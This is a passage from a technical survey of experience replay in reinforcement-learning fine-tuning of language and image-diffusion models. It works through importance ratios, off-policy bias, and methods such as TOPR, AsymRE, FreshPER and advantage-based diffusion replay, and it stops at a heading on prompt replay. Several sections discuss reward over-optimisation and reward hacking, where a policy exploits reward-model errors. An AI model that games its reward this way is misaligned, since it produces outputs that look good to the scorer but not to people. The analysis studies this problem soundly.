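Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, tested how noise affects TD errors. Their simplest task has five options with the same average reward but different amounts of randomness. Random rewards keep producing large TD errors even after the critic has learned the average and has nothing left to learn. Prioritising by TD error therefore replayed the noisiest options too often, and the critic learned the averages more slowly than it did with a priority based on how often each option had already been replayed.

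They propose a priority that uses an ensemble of critics to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty:

$$p_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1+\frac{\text{uncertainty that learning can reduce}}{\text{randomness that it cannot}}\right)$$

The formula measures how much information a learner would gain from one more observation, under the same normal model as above. If the reducible uncertainty is 1, the priority is 0.80 when the randomness is 0.25 and 0.11 when it is 4. In 57 Atari games with three runs each, prioritising by this formula gave a higher median score than prioritising by TD error, including when both methods used the same ensemble.

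Noise doesn't explain every failure of prioritising. In a maze with random rewards along the way, Carrasco-Davis and colleagues found that TD-error priorities concentrated on the noisy squares but still led to faster learning than uniform replay. Panahi and colleagues tried a different remedy for noise, using a learned estimate of the average TD error as the priority so that random fluctuations cancel out. This was more robust than the simplest prioritised method when the reward was noisy, but with neural networks it generally did no better than uniform replay. They conclude that noise is probably not why uniform replay outperforms prioritised replay. But the rewards in their main control tasks had little randomness, so the conclusion may not extend to training on an inaccurate reward model.

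### Reward over-optimisation

Reward over-optimisation occurs when a policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while the true quality of its outputs levels off or declines. The policies that Oh and colleagues trained with a weak judge show this pattern. They won most comparisons but lost accuracy on general benchmarks. Over-optimisation results from selection, because training makes overrated outputs more probable along with good ones.

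Some reward model errors are systematic. A model that adds half a point for length does so for every long answer, so fresh samples don't remove the bias. Other errors affect only a particular output, such as a high score for one oddly phrased sentence. Fresh samples tend to average these out, while replay trains on the same output repeatedly and may teach the policy to repeat the error. Prioritising by advantage increases this risk because it favours the outputs that appear most successful.

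Faster learning might also make over-optimisation start earlier. If a teacher answers queries at a fixed rate per new trajectory, a policy that needs half as many trajectories to learn starts to exploit an error in the reward model after half as many labels. The teacher therefore has fewer chances to correct the reward model before the policy exploits the error.

The experiments with prioritised replay described above can't show how large this effect is, because their rewards came from a game, a simulator or an answer checker, not a learned reward model that the policy could exploit. A suitable test would train separate policies with fresh data, uniform replay or prioritised replay, all against the same fixed reward model, and have people or a much stronger judge assess the outputs at regular intervals. Comparing the policies at equal reward-model scores would show whether replay produces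 worse outputs, and comparing them after equal numbers of gradient steps would show whether it makes output quality start to decline earlier.

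## The bias from trajectories produced by an older policy

A trajectory from an older version of the policy can bias the current policy's updates even if its score is perfectly accurate. The policy gradient is an average over trajectories from the current policy, but a replay buffer holds trajectories from earlier ones. PEBBLE largely avoids this problem with its critic. But *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* describes off-policy training with a critic as largely unexplored for language models, so replay there usually has to work with policy gradients.

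### Why old data gives the wrong gradient

Suppose a policy can give only two answers to a question: A, which scores 1, and B, which scores 0.5. The old policy gave each answer half the time, and the current policy gives A with probability 0.8. This probability is controlled by a single weight, which makes A more likely when raised. With a softmax, the logarithm of A's probability has a gradient of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, and the logarithm of B's has a gradient of −0.8.

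With fresh answers, the average update is

$$0.8 \times 1 \times 0.2 \;-\; 0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = +0.08$$

so training makes the better answer more likely. With answers from the old policy, it is

$$0.5 \times 1 \times 0.2 \;-\; 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = -0.10$$

and training makes the better answer less likely, although both scores are correct. The error arises because B appears in the old data two and a half times as often as the current policy would produce it.

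The importance ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for A and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for B. Multiplying each update by its ratio restores the correct average:

$$0.5 \times 1.6 \times 1 \times 0.2 \;-\; 0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 = +0.08$$

This correction increases the variance. If the old policy had given A only 1% of the time, A's ratio would be 80 and B's about 0.2. More than a third of batches of 100 old answers would then contain no A. In a batch with exactly one A, that answer would have a weight of 80, and the 99 copies of B would have a combined weight of 20. The average over many batches is still correct, but the estimate from a single batch is unreliable.

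Long answers make this much worse, because the ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the current policy gives each of 1,000 tokens 1.01 times the probability the older policy gave it, the answer's ratio is about 21,000. The ratio's variance typically grows exponentially with the answer's length. In *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) therefore consider whole-answer ratios impractical for language models.

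### How many fresh trajectories an old batch is worth

The effective sample size estimates how many fresh trajectories would give as precise an average as $n$ old, reweighted ones. Ma and colleagues use it to justify their method of favouring recent trajectories. Write $\pi$ for the current policy, $\mu$ for the old one and $\rho = \pi/\mu$ for the ratio. The standard approximation is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+\text{Var}_\mu(\rho)}$$

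where the variance is over outputs from the old policy. A limit in terms of policy drift follows in three steps:

1. The average ratio is 1, because $\sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} = \sum_y \pi(y) = 1$.
2. The variance is therefore the average of $(\rho-1)^2$, which is the definition of the chi-squared divergence between the two policies. It also equals the average of $\rho^2$ minus 1, so $n_{\text{eff}} = n/\mathbb{E}_\mu[\rho^2]$.
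3. The average of $\rho^2$ over old outputs equals the average of $\rho$ over current outputs. Since an average of exponentials is never smaller than the exponential of the average, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\rho] = \mathbb{E}_\pi[e^{\log\rho}] \ge e^{\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log\rho]}$.

The exponent in the last expression is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio over the current policy's outputs. Its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The result is

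$$n_{\text{eff}} \le n\,e^{-\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)}$$

In the two-answer example, when the old policy gives each answer half the time, the variance of the importance weights is 0.36, so 100 old answers are worth about 74 fresh ones. The KL divergence is 0.19 nats, which means they could be worth at most 82. If the old policy gave A only 1% of the time, 100 old answers would be worth fewer than two fresh ones.

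A tiny drift per token is enough to cause a similar loss in a long answer. Shifting an even choice between two tokens to 52–48 is a drift of roughly 0.001 nats. Over 2,000 tokens, a drift of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 2 nats, and since $e^{-2}$ is 0.135, 100 old answers have an effective sample size of at most 13.5.

The number of effective answers may be far lower. If the drift consists of many small, independent changes, the average of $\rho^2$ is close to $e^{2\,\text{KL}}$, which leaves 1.8 effective answers out of 100. These figures apply to fully corrected averages, and most practical methods accept some bias to avoid such a loss.

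### Reducing variance by accepting bias

**Truncating the ratios** caps the weight of any one answer. In the two-answer example, a cap of 1 lowers A's weight from 1.6 to 1 and leaves B's at 0.4. The variance of the weights drops from 0.36 to 0.09, but the average update also drops, from 0.08 to 0.02. Truncation gives too little weight to answers that have become more likely under the current policy.

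**PPO's clipping** works for a few steps on a fresh batch, but in an old batch, the probabilities of many outputs have already changed as much as clipping allows, so those outputs get no further update. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on a fixed set of answers, and PPO made little progress for this reason.

**Per-token ratios**, which GRPO uses, avoid multiplying thousands of numbers. They correct for changes in each token's probability given the text before it, but not for changes in the probability of that text. For example, the old policy may have begun half its answers with a guess, while the current policy does so 5% of the time. If both policies continue the same way after the guess, every later token has a ratio of 1, and training gives those continuations ten times too much weight.

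The choice between computing ratios per token or per answer also matters when the generation software and the training software assign different probabilities to the same answer. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that truncating ratios, or dropping answers with extreme ones, sometimes only delayed training collapse. In *LongCat-Next* (2026), most tokens in an affected answer differed in probability by about 0.001 between the two programs, but a single token could fall from above 0.4 to about 0.01. That token alone would divide the ratio of the whole answer by about 40. This mismatch occurs even without replay, and replay adds the drift between policies to it.

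Keeping only recent data limits the drift but doesn't correct for it. If the policy moves 0.05 nats per update, the effective share is at most 78% after five updates and 37% after 20. A shorter window leaves less bias but gives fewer chances to reuse each trajectory.

Without the correction, the current policy partly imitates the older one. In the two-answer example, uncorrected training on the same old data converges to a probability of two thirds for A. This is better than the old policy's 50% but worse than the 80% the current policy had already reached.

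Another way to use old answers is to add a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. Cao and colleagues call a method consistent if it leaves the optimal policy unchanged once reached. They prove that without a penalty, a policy gradient method of the usual form needs whole-answer ratios to be consistent. With a penalty, it can be consistent without any ratios if the baseline equals the average penalised score.

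This works because every answer has the same penalised score at the penalised optimum. For example, suppose answers A and B have rewards of 1 and 0.5, the reference model gives them equally often, and the penalty is 0.25 times the logarithm of each answer's probability relative to the reference. The best policy then gives A 88% of the time. A's penalised score is 1 − 0.25 × ln(0.88/0.5), and B's is 0.5 − 0.25 × ln(0.12/0.5), both about 0.86. All advantages are therefore zero, so old answers no longer change the policy, whichever policy produced them.

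The bias is now in the goal, since the best policy without the KL penalty would always give A. The proof also doesn't show how quickly a large model would reach that goal. Ma and colleagues found that removing the penalty improved their replay runs with small models, possibly because the penalty had suppressed useful updates from old trajectories.

### Why old failures do more harm than old successes

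An old answer with a high score loses its influence as training makes it more likely, because the logarithm of a probability cannot rise above 0. The logarithm has no lower limit, so an old answer with a low score keeps its influence as it becomes less likely, and training can keep lowering its probability indefinitely.

With a softmax policy, the push on an answer's own score before normalisation is proportional to one minus the answer's probability. At a probability of 0.5, this factor is 0.5. It falls to 0.1 if training raises the probability to 0.9, and rises to 0.9 if training lowers the probability to 0.1. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*. For robots with continuous movements and a normally distributed policy, the push away from a bad action grows without limit as the policy moves away from that action.

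On-policy training rarely penalises a bad answer once the policy has become unlikely to give it, because the policy then rarely samples it. A replay buffer still holds the answer, so the trainer may draw it as often as before and keep lowering its probability. The lost probability goes to other outputs, which may include nonsense that no one has scored.

Huo and colleagues also analyse training that reuses a fixed set of successes and failures indefinitely. If the successes have more total weight, the policy can settle at a stable point. If the weights are equal, it usually keeps drifting, and if the failures have more weight, no stable point exists. Subtracting the group's mean score, as GRPO does, makes the two totals equal. Uncorrected replay with this common baseline is therefore an equal-weight case, although real training usually adds fresh data before the policy drifts far.

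### Treating successes and failures differently

Tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR), by Le Roux and colleagues, builds on REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient algorithm. It weights every high-scoring answer by 1 and every low-scoring answer by its importance ratio, capped at 1. The table compares these weights with those of other methods for an answer that has become ten times less likely and one that has become three times more likely.

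| Method | High score, ratio 0.1 | Low score, ratio 0.1 | High score, ratio 3 | Low score, ratio 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No correction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Successes only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Full ratio | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 | 3 |
| Ratio truncated at 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| TOPR | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

TOPR reduces a failure's weight towards zero as the policy learns to avoid it, but keeps a success at full weight even if the policy has become unlikely to produce it. The remaining bias is towards the good answers that the old policy wrote.

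Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR by training an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16 answers to each of about 7,500 school mathematics problems. Right answers scored +1 and wrong answers scored −1. Training without a correction worked well at first and then collapsed, and by the end most outputs had no answer in the required format. TOPR kept improving and outperformed PPO and DPO. It also did substantially better than training on right answers alone, so the wrong answers contained useful information.

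TOPR's advantage over simpler ratios is less clear. Full ratios performed as well as TOPR under the default settings, partly because the training software limited the size of each update. When Le Roux and colleagues loosened that limit and used data with 60% failures, full ratios made the model worse, while TOPR still improved it. Ratios truncated at 1 reached a slightly higher best accuracy than TOPR, but worked less well when successes were rare.

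*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) introduces AsymRE, which uses no ratios and instead lowers the baseline slightly below the group's mean score. If two of eight answers are right, and right answers score +1 and wrong ones −1, the mean is −0.5. With that mean as the baseline, the right answers have a total advantage of 3 and the wrong ones −3. A baseline of −0.6 changes these totals to 3.2 and −2.4, so the right answers have more weight.

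Changing the baseline would make no difference to the average update if the data came from the current policy. In a simplified setting with a separate adjustable number for each answer, Arnal and colleagues prove that when the data come from an older policy, a baseline below that policy's mean score leads to a policy at least as good as the old one. When the baseline reaches the mean, the policy generally collapses onto a single answer, not necessarily the best one. A baseline far below the mean is safe but slows learning.

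They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on competition mathematics, replacing the old policy with the current one every 250 steps. All seven runs with the ordinary baseline collapsed, while seven runs with the baseline lowered by 0.1 stayed stable. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) tested a similar baseline on a different model. The average score rose from 46.4 to about 48.5, but the gains were inconsistent across benchmarks. Lowering the baseline may therefore prevent collapse more reliably than it improves accuracy.

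Lowering the baseline by some amount adds that amount to every answer's advantage, which is the same as adding a term that imitates all the old answers, good and bad. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) makes this bias explicit. Cao and colleagues see this imitation as useful caution because it keeps the policy near behaviour that the data covers.

AsymRE reduces the influence of failures, whereas TOPR worked best when successes had only about 10% to 20% of the total weight in the data. TOPR can use so many failures because its ratios shrink their weight as the policy becomes less likely to produce them. Computing these ratios requires the old policy's stored probabilities. *ASymPO* (2026) aims for a similar balance without those probabilities, by adjusting for how unlikely successes and failures have become under the current policy.

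Both sets of experiments used automatic checkers, which clearly separate success from failure. With a reward model trained on comparisons, the trainer has to choose the cutoff. The reward model's errors also matter more under TOPR, because an overrated old answer keeps its full weight even after the policy has become less likely to produce it.

### Priorities that fade with age

Prioritised sampling can make the problem worse, because an old trajectory with a high priority may keep returning long after the policy has changed. FreshPER, the method of Ma and colleagues, reduces each priority with age:

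$$p_i = p_i^{\text{base}}\, e^{-\Delta_i/\tau}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the trajectory's age in training steps and $\tau$ sets the speed of decay. The priority halves every $\tau \ln 2$ steps, or about 347 steps at the default $\tau$ of 500. A trajectory's base priority of 3 drops to 0.41 after 1,000 steps, so the trainer is more likely to draw a fresh trajectory with a priority of 1.

The exponential form comes from the limit $n e^{-\text{KL}}$, with the KL divergence replaced by a constant times the age. Ma and colleagues call this replacement a heuristic. The divergence depends on the learning rate, which falls during their runs, and it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps when a policy moves steadily in one direction. Two trajectories of the same age can also differ greatly in how likely the current policy is to produce them. Age is practical to use because finding it doesn't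 require running the model again.

Ma and colleagues compared FreshPER with on-policy training and with prioritised replay without age decay. They used eight tasks, one of them in both a text and an image version, and models of 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Replay brought little or no benefit on two easy tasks, which served as controls. The table gives the best result of each run on the other tasks.

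| Task | Model size | On-policy | Prioritised, no decay | FreshPER |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Answering questions by searching | 7B | 0.508 | 0.336 | 0.742 |
| Competition mathematics | 7B | 0.205 | 0.168 | 0.242 |
| Sokoban puzzle, simple | 0.5B | 0.493 | −0.907 | 2.304 |
| Sokoban puzzle, hard | 0.5B | −0.842 | −0.847 | −0.512 |
| Frozen lake, text | 0.5B | 0.297 | 0.281 | 0.305 |
| Frozen lake, images | 3B | 0.270 | 0.250 | 0.630 |
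| Geometry questions | 3B | 0.475 | 0.447 | 0.481 |

The reported gains over on-policy training include 46% on the search task, from 50.8% to 74.2% correct, and 367% on simple Sokoban. The Sokoban percentage is hard to interpret because scores range from −1 to +3. If the scale ran from 0 to 4 instead, the same gain would be 121%. The gain is still large, at 45% of the scale. On the text version of frozen lake, the difference is about one episode in a test batch of 128.

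Without age decay, prioritised replay did worse than on-policy training on all seven tasks, though only slightly on hard Sokoban. Old priorities may be the reason, but the version without decay also used weights to correct for uneven sampling, which FreshPER by default did not.

The decay was also quite weak. The image version of frozen lake ran for only 100 steps, so with the settings used, the trainer would draw the oldest trajectory 89% as often as a new one with the same reward. Such a small change in sampling seems unlikely to explain a success rate of 0.63 instead of 0.25.

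A test on simple Sokoban isolates the effect of the decay better, because only $\tau$ changed. The best score was 2.30 with $\tau$ at 500, 1.50 at 1,000 and −0.90 at 1,500. But on the text version of frozen lake, 1,000 worked best and 500 worst, so the best decay speed depends on the task. All these results come from a single random seed, and reporting the best score from each run favours methods whose results fluctuate.

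FreshPER also took two replay updates after each update on fresh data, while the on-policy baseline took none. Part of its gain could therefore come from the extra gradient steps. There was no uniform replay baseline either, so the contribution of prioritising is unknown. The rewards came from puzzles, answer checks and other automatic environments, so the experiments saved no human labels and didn't test how age decay works with an imperfect reward model.

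## A direct test on image generators

Ma and colleagues compared the scores that policies reached, not the feedback needed to reach them. Zhu, Shrivastava and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *Selective Timestep Weighting and Advantage-Based Replay for Sample-Efficient Diffusion RLHF*, count reward queries directly. They fine-tune an image generator and record its score against the number of images judged so far. Each new image takes one query, so replay saves one query for every new image it makes unnecessary. A program or a frozen reward model answers these queries, not a person.

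### How denoising becomes a trajectory

*Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes how a diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to real images. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at each step, guided by a text prompt. Many models do this on a latent, a compressed version of the image.

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, treat each denoising step as an action. The situation consists of the prompt $c$, the step number and the current noisy latent $x_t$. The action is the slightly cleaner latent $x_{t-1}$. The reward is zero until the last step, when the finished image $x_0$ receives its score $r(x_0,c)$. They call this algorithm denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO).

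Splitting the picture into steps solves a technical problem. A policy gradient needs the probability of each action, but nobody can compute the exact probability that a diffusion model produces a particular finished image. The probability of a single step is easy to compute. The network predicts a mean $\mu_\theta$ for the next latent, and the sampler adds normally distributed noise of a fixed size $\sigma_t$, so

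$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\rVert^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}$$

Training moves the predicted mean towards the latent that the sampler drew if the image scores well, and away from it if the image scores badly relative to the others.

The version of DDPO that takes several gradient steps per batch estimates the direction of improvement as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\rho_t\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\;r(x_0,c)\right]$$

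where $\rho_t$ is the importance ratio for one step, and PPO's clipping limits its effect. Suppose one number in the latent had a predicted mean of 0.50 and a noise size of 0.1, and the sampler drew 0.60. If an update moves the mean to 0.52, the ratio is $e^{0.18}$, or about 1.2. A latent contains thousands of such numbers and their log ratios add up, so even small changes in the means can produce an extreme ratio for the whole step.

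*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) notes that these ratios let DDPO make several updates per reward query. Like PPO, DDPO then discards each batch before generating the next.

### Twenty queries, thirty-six training trajectories

Zhu and colleagues keep the discarded trajectories for a while. The workshop version of their paper describes each round of training, called an epoch, as follows:

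1. The policy generates new images, and the reward function scores each one.
2. The policy trains on all the new trajectories.
3. The trainer retrieves the stored trajectories with the largest absolute advantage from the last three epochs, and the policy trains on those.
4. The new trajectories enter the buffer, and those that are too old leave it.

Taking the absolute value means that the trainer replays both unusually good and unusually bad images.

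The experiments ran on four GPUs. Each generated five images per epoch and retrieved four old ones, which gives these totals per epoch:

| Cost | DDPO | With replay |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human labels | 0 | 0 |
| Queries to the reward function | 20 | 20 |
| Generated images | 20 | 20 |
| Trajectories used in training | 20 | 36 |
| Gradient steps, in batches of four | 5 | 9 |

The replay ratio is therefore 36/20, or 1.8. After 4,000 queries (200 epochs), DDPO has trained on 4,000 trajectories and the replay version on about 7,200.

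Replay reduces total gradient computation only if the saving ratio is above 1.8. At a ratio of 2, DDPO trains on 40 trajectories for every 36 in the replay version, so the two do almost the same amount of gradient computation. At a ratio of 6, DDPO trains on 120 for every 36. At a ratio of 1.5, the replay version would need fewer queries but 20% more gradient computation than DDPO.

The same figure implies that replay alone would reduce the number of queries by a factor of at most 1.8 if an old trajectory were as informative as an average new one. A larger reduction would require either selected trajectories that are more informative than average or some other improvement to the training.

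Once the buffer is full, the trainer picks 16 of 60 trajectories. If advantages follow a normal distribution, the selected ones have an average absolute advantage of about 1.6, twice the average for all images, so each replayed image affects the policy about twice as much as a typical new one. The trainer can also reuse an image with a large enough advantage in each of the next three epochs, so it would use about a quarter of all images four times and the rest only once.

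### Replay without a correction for the older policy

The workshop version describes PPO's clipped ratio in its background section, but the training loss it gives for both new and replayed images is

$$-\sum_t A\,w(t)\,\log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$$

Here $A$ is the image's advantage and $w(t)$ is a weight for the denoising step. The loss contains no importance ratio, so a replayed image counts as if the current policy had just produced it.

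The short window limits the resulting bias. Zhu and colleagues kept only the last few epochs to avoid trajectories unlike those of the current policy. With nine gradient steps per epoch, a replayed trajectory is at most about 27 steps old. Its scores stay valid because the reward functions are fixed, and the average score used to compute its stored advantage has little time to change.

A longer window might still need a correction, especially for replayed failures. The workshop version does not compare windows of different lengths or apply importance ratios to the replayed images, so it does not show how much bias the method can tolerate.

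### A second change, to the denoising steps

Apart from replay, the method also changes how much each denoising step contributes to training. DDPO gives every step in a trajectory the same advantage. If a picture's advantage is +2, training makes all 20 steps more likely, including any that hardly affected the result.

Zhu and colleagues derive a different division. Let $V$ be the expected final score at a given point in the denoising. The advantage of one step is then the change in $V$ that it causes, and the changes over all the steps add up to the difference between the final score and the score expected at the start. If these changes are independent and normally distributed around zero with variances $\sigma_t^2$, the expected share of step $k$ is

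$$\frac{\sigma_k^2}{\sum_t\sigma_t^2}$$

In a three-step example with variances of 4, 1 and 1, a total advantage of 3 would divide into 2, 0.5 and 0.5.

To measure the variances, Zhu and colleagues stopped the denoising at different points, continued from each in several random ways, and compared the final scores. The variance fell steadily during denoising, so early steps should get more weight. Measuring it this way during training would require many extra images and queries, which would defeat the purpose. They instead use the squared change in the latent at each step, which requires no extra images or queries. On all five rewards, this weighting worked better than the others they tried.

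Other work supports giving more weight to early steps, when the image is still very noisy. *ReCAST* (2026) lists two methods that concentrate the reward signal on these steps. The step weights could therefore account for much of the saving even if the buffer contributed little.

*Elucidating the Design Space of Regression-based Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests similar factors separately in a different training method, which adds fresh noise to finished images and trains on the result. When the noise levels followed those of the sampler, using each image eight times instead of once raised the evaluation reward from 0.972 to 0.975. When they were drawn uniformly, the same change lowered it from 0.964 to 0.953, and the run with eight copies lost another 0.086 before it ended. The choice of noise levels mattered more than the amount of reuse. The copies came from the current batch,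 so the experiment does not measure the value of older images.

### Results at equal numbers of queries

Zhu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.5 as the policy and trained only a small set of added weights. They took the 45 animal prompts from the original DDPO work and applied their two changes to three algorithms, DDPO, DPOK and B2-DiffuRL. Each curve averages three runs with different random seeds.

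Five automatic rewards replaced human judges. Two depend only on the size of the image file after JPEG compression, with the policy trained to minimise it for one and maximise it for the other. Black and colleagues introduced these as a convenient test because a program can compute file size exactly but users can't control it through the prompt. The third, an aesthetic score, comes from a simple model trained on 176,000 human ratings. The other two, HPS v2 and ImageReward, are reward models trained on human feedback about appearance and fit to the prompt.

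With both changes together, the policy needed between a half and a sixth as many queries as the baselines. In their abstract, Zhu and colleagues report only the top of this range, an improvement of up to six times. The sixfold figure is hard to interpret because the workshop version presents the comparison as curves and gives no target score for each saving ratio. The curves are also running averages over 500 queries. If each average covers the preceding 500, smoothing delays both curves by roughly 250 queries and makes early savings look smaller. For example, a true comparison of 500 to 3,000 queries would appear as 750 to 3,250, and a ratio of 6 would look like 4.3.

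A separate test gives exact scores. After 4,000 queries, the policies drew 45 animals that had not appeared in training:

| Reward | Untrained | DDPO | DDPO with both changes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Aesthetic score | 5.44 | 5.48 | 5.66 |
| Small file (negative size) | −118.75 | −112.79 | −44.25 |
| Large file (size) | 118.76 | 124.48 | 233.28 |
| ImageReward | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| HPS v2 | 0.284 | 0.289 | 0.300 |

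When the goal was smaller files, DDPO reduced file size by 5% and the augmented version reduced it by 63%. When the goal was larger files, DDPO increased file size by 5% and the augmented version nearly doubled it. On the three rewards based on human judgements, the augmented version's improvement over the untrained model was 3.4 to 5.5 times as large as DDPO's. These figures compare gains at a fixed number of queries, so they don't measure how many queries the augmented version saves.

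DDPO had barely begun to learn after 4,000 queries, so the comparison covers an early part of training, where a method that starts faster has a big advantage. Both versions used the same settings, taken largely from *Using Human Feedback to Fine tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward* (2024). DDPO might do better with settings chosen for so few queries.

The ablation tested neither change, replay alone, step weighting alone, and both together. Each change improved query efficiency, and the combination was consistently best. But the workshop version gives no separate saving ratio for replay, and the scores on new animals are only for the full combination. If the two effects multiply, a sixfold query saving could come from a factor of 1.5 for replay and 4 for weighting, or the reverse.

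### Is it the selection or the extra training?

Replay adds 80% more training trajectories, so Zhu and colleagues checked whether the extra training alone could explain its benefit. They compared replay of the largest advantages with three alternatives:

- replaying random trajectories from earlier epochs
- repeating random trajectories from the current epoch
- raising the learning rate in proportion to the extra gradient steps

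Selecting by absolute advantage did better than all three alternatives, averaged over three seeds. Random replay was tested on all five rewards and consistently learned more slowly. Ma and colleagues ran no such controls.

A useful missing control would repeat the trajectories with the largest absolute advantage from the current epoch. The existing controls show that old, selected trajectories work better than random ones, whether old or new. If new, selected trajectories worked equally well, a trainer could get the same saving without a buffer. The three-epoch buffer can be more selective because it draws on 60 trajectories instead of 20, but only an experiment could show whether that outweighs the staleness.

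Selection does help without replay in *ExploreNet* (2026), a method for choosing the random noise in image generation. *ExploreNet* generated 16 new images per prompt and trained on eight of them. Learning was fastest with the eight images whose rewards were most spread out and slowest with the eight whose rewards were least spread out. This order held on eight of nine evaluation measures. The most spread-out rewards lie far above or below the average, much like those of the images that Zhu and colleagues replay. However, this version of selection uses extra queries instead of saving them, because half of the scored images are never used in training.

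The controls also don't equalise the size of the updates. Random replay uses the same number of trajectories, but the selected trajectories have larger advantages and so produce larger gradients. The optimiser, AdamW, rescales gradients, and a separate limit caps their size, which partly evens out this difference. Tuning the learning rate separately for random replay would show whether the remaining difference affects the comparison.

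### What automatic scores can't establish

People supplied the ratings behind three of the reward functions before this training started, and no one judged images during it. Replay therefore reduced only the number of reward-function calls and generated images. When the reward is a file size, each call takes almost no computation, so the saving comes from generating fewer images.

The file-size rewards also contain no scoring errors that prioritisation could select. The other three rewards can be wrong, but Zhu and colleagues measure success with the same reward functions they train on, so a policy that exploited an error in the aesthetic score would appear to learn faster.

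The workshop version shows sample images from successive stages of training and acknowledges that the later ones are over-optimised, a problem it calls common to all RLHF methods. *iADD* (2026) attributes reward hacking (the policy exploiting flaws in its reward) in standard DDPO to spreading a single final score equally over all the steps. If that is right, the step weights might delay the problem, but the workshop version does not test this.

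The only independent check is a CLIP score, which uses a separate network to measure how well an image fits its prompt. On 1,000 images per policy after 4,000 queries, it compares as follows:

| Reward used in training | DDPO | DDPO with both changes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Aesthetic score | 0.289 | 0.311 |
| Small file | 0.305 | 0.298 |
| Large file | 0.299 | 0.310 |
| ImageReward | 0.308 | 0.312 |
| HPS v2 | 0.304 | 0.300 |

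Zhu and colleagues report no degradation, but the score is lower on two of the five rewards. The drops are small (0.007 and 0.004), and without a measure of variation between runs, they could be due to chance. On the reward for small files, the drop is also modest given the far greater reduction in file size. But the comparison leaves out the untrained model, so we can't tell whether training made both versions match the prompt less well.

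A test with people would be closest to the method's purpose. *Using Human Feedback to Fine tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward* introduced D3PO, which trains a diffusion model directly on human preferences, so every query takes a person's time. Zhu and colleagues suggest extending their work to such methods. The extension would need a different way of setting priorities, because a choice between two images shows which one the person prefers but not by how much.

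### Saving queries with a learned reward

Uehara, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Feedback Efficient Online Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models*, also keep old images and their scores, but use them to train a reward model instead of replaying them to the policy. They consider feedback that is slow or expensive, such as a person's opinion of a picture or a laboratory test of a molecule. Their method, SEIKO, repeats three stages. It first generates samples from the current diffusion model and gets a score for each. It then fits a reward model and an estimate of that model's uncertainty to all the samples scored so far. Finally, it trains the diffusion model against the reward model, without new queries to the true source of feedback.

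In the last stage, the diffusion model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat r(x)+\hat g(x)\big]-\alpha\,\text{KL}_{\text{original}}-\beta\,\text{KL}_{\text{previous}}$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward and $\hat g$ is the uncertainty, a bound that the prediction error should exceed only rarely. The two KL terms penalise moving away from the original model and from the previous iteration's model.

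Adding the uncertainty to the predicted reward directs queries to samples that might be very good. Suppose one kind of image has a predicted reward of 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has 0.5 with an uncertainty of 0.3. The totals are 0.65 and 0.8, so the policy moves towards the second kind and the next queries test it. This uncertainty bonus shrinks as scores accumulate. In the simplest linear case, with a single constant feature and a standard regularising term of 1, the bonus after $n$ samples is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n+1}$, a factor that falls from 0.5 after three samples to 0.1 after 99.

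With this approach, the amount of policy training is not tied to the number of queries. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, 20 queries support 36 training trajectories. With SEIKO, the policy can generate and train on as many samples between rounds of feedback as the developer's budget allows, because the reward model scores them. The policy trains on its own current output, and the old samples serve only as scored examples for the reward model, so they need no importance ratios. If the feedback is noisy, fitting a reward model to many samples can also average out some of the noise, which replay alone cannot do.

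In exchange, the developer has to generate more samples, run the reward model on them and retrain it after each round. Uehara and colleagues report better feedback efficiency than earlier methods on images, biological sequences and molecules, and they prove a limit on how much reward the method loses while learning. The proof assumes that $\hat g$ is at least as large as the reward model's error, but only for feasible samples, such as natural images or physically possible molecules. The KL penalties are meant to keep the policy generating such samples.

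## Reusing scored answers in language-model training

In language-model training, answer replay keeps each answer with its score so that the model can train on both again. Prompt replay keeps only the prompt, so the current policy writes new answers to it, and each new answer needs its own score.

Suppose each update uses 64 prompts with eight answers each, and half of the prompts come from a buffer. Answer replay generates and scores 256 new answers per update, while prompt replay generates and scores 512, as many as training without a buffer. Prompt replay avoids the bias from older policies because the current policy generates every answer, but it reduces scoring calls only if the policy needs fewer updates or the trainer discards fewer answers.

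### Replaying prompts

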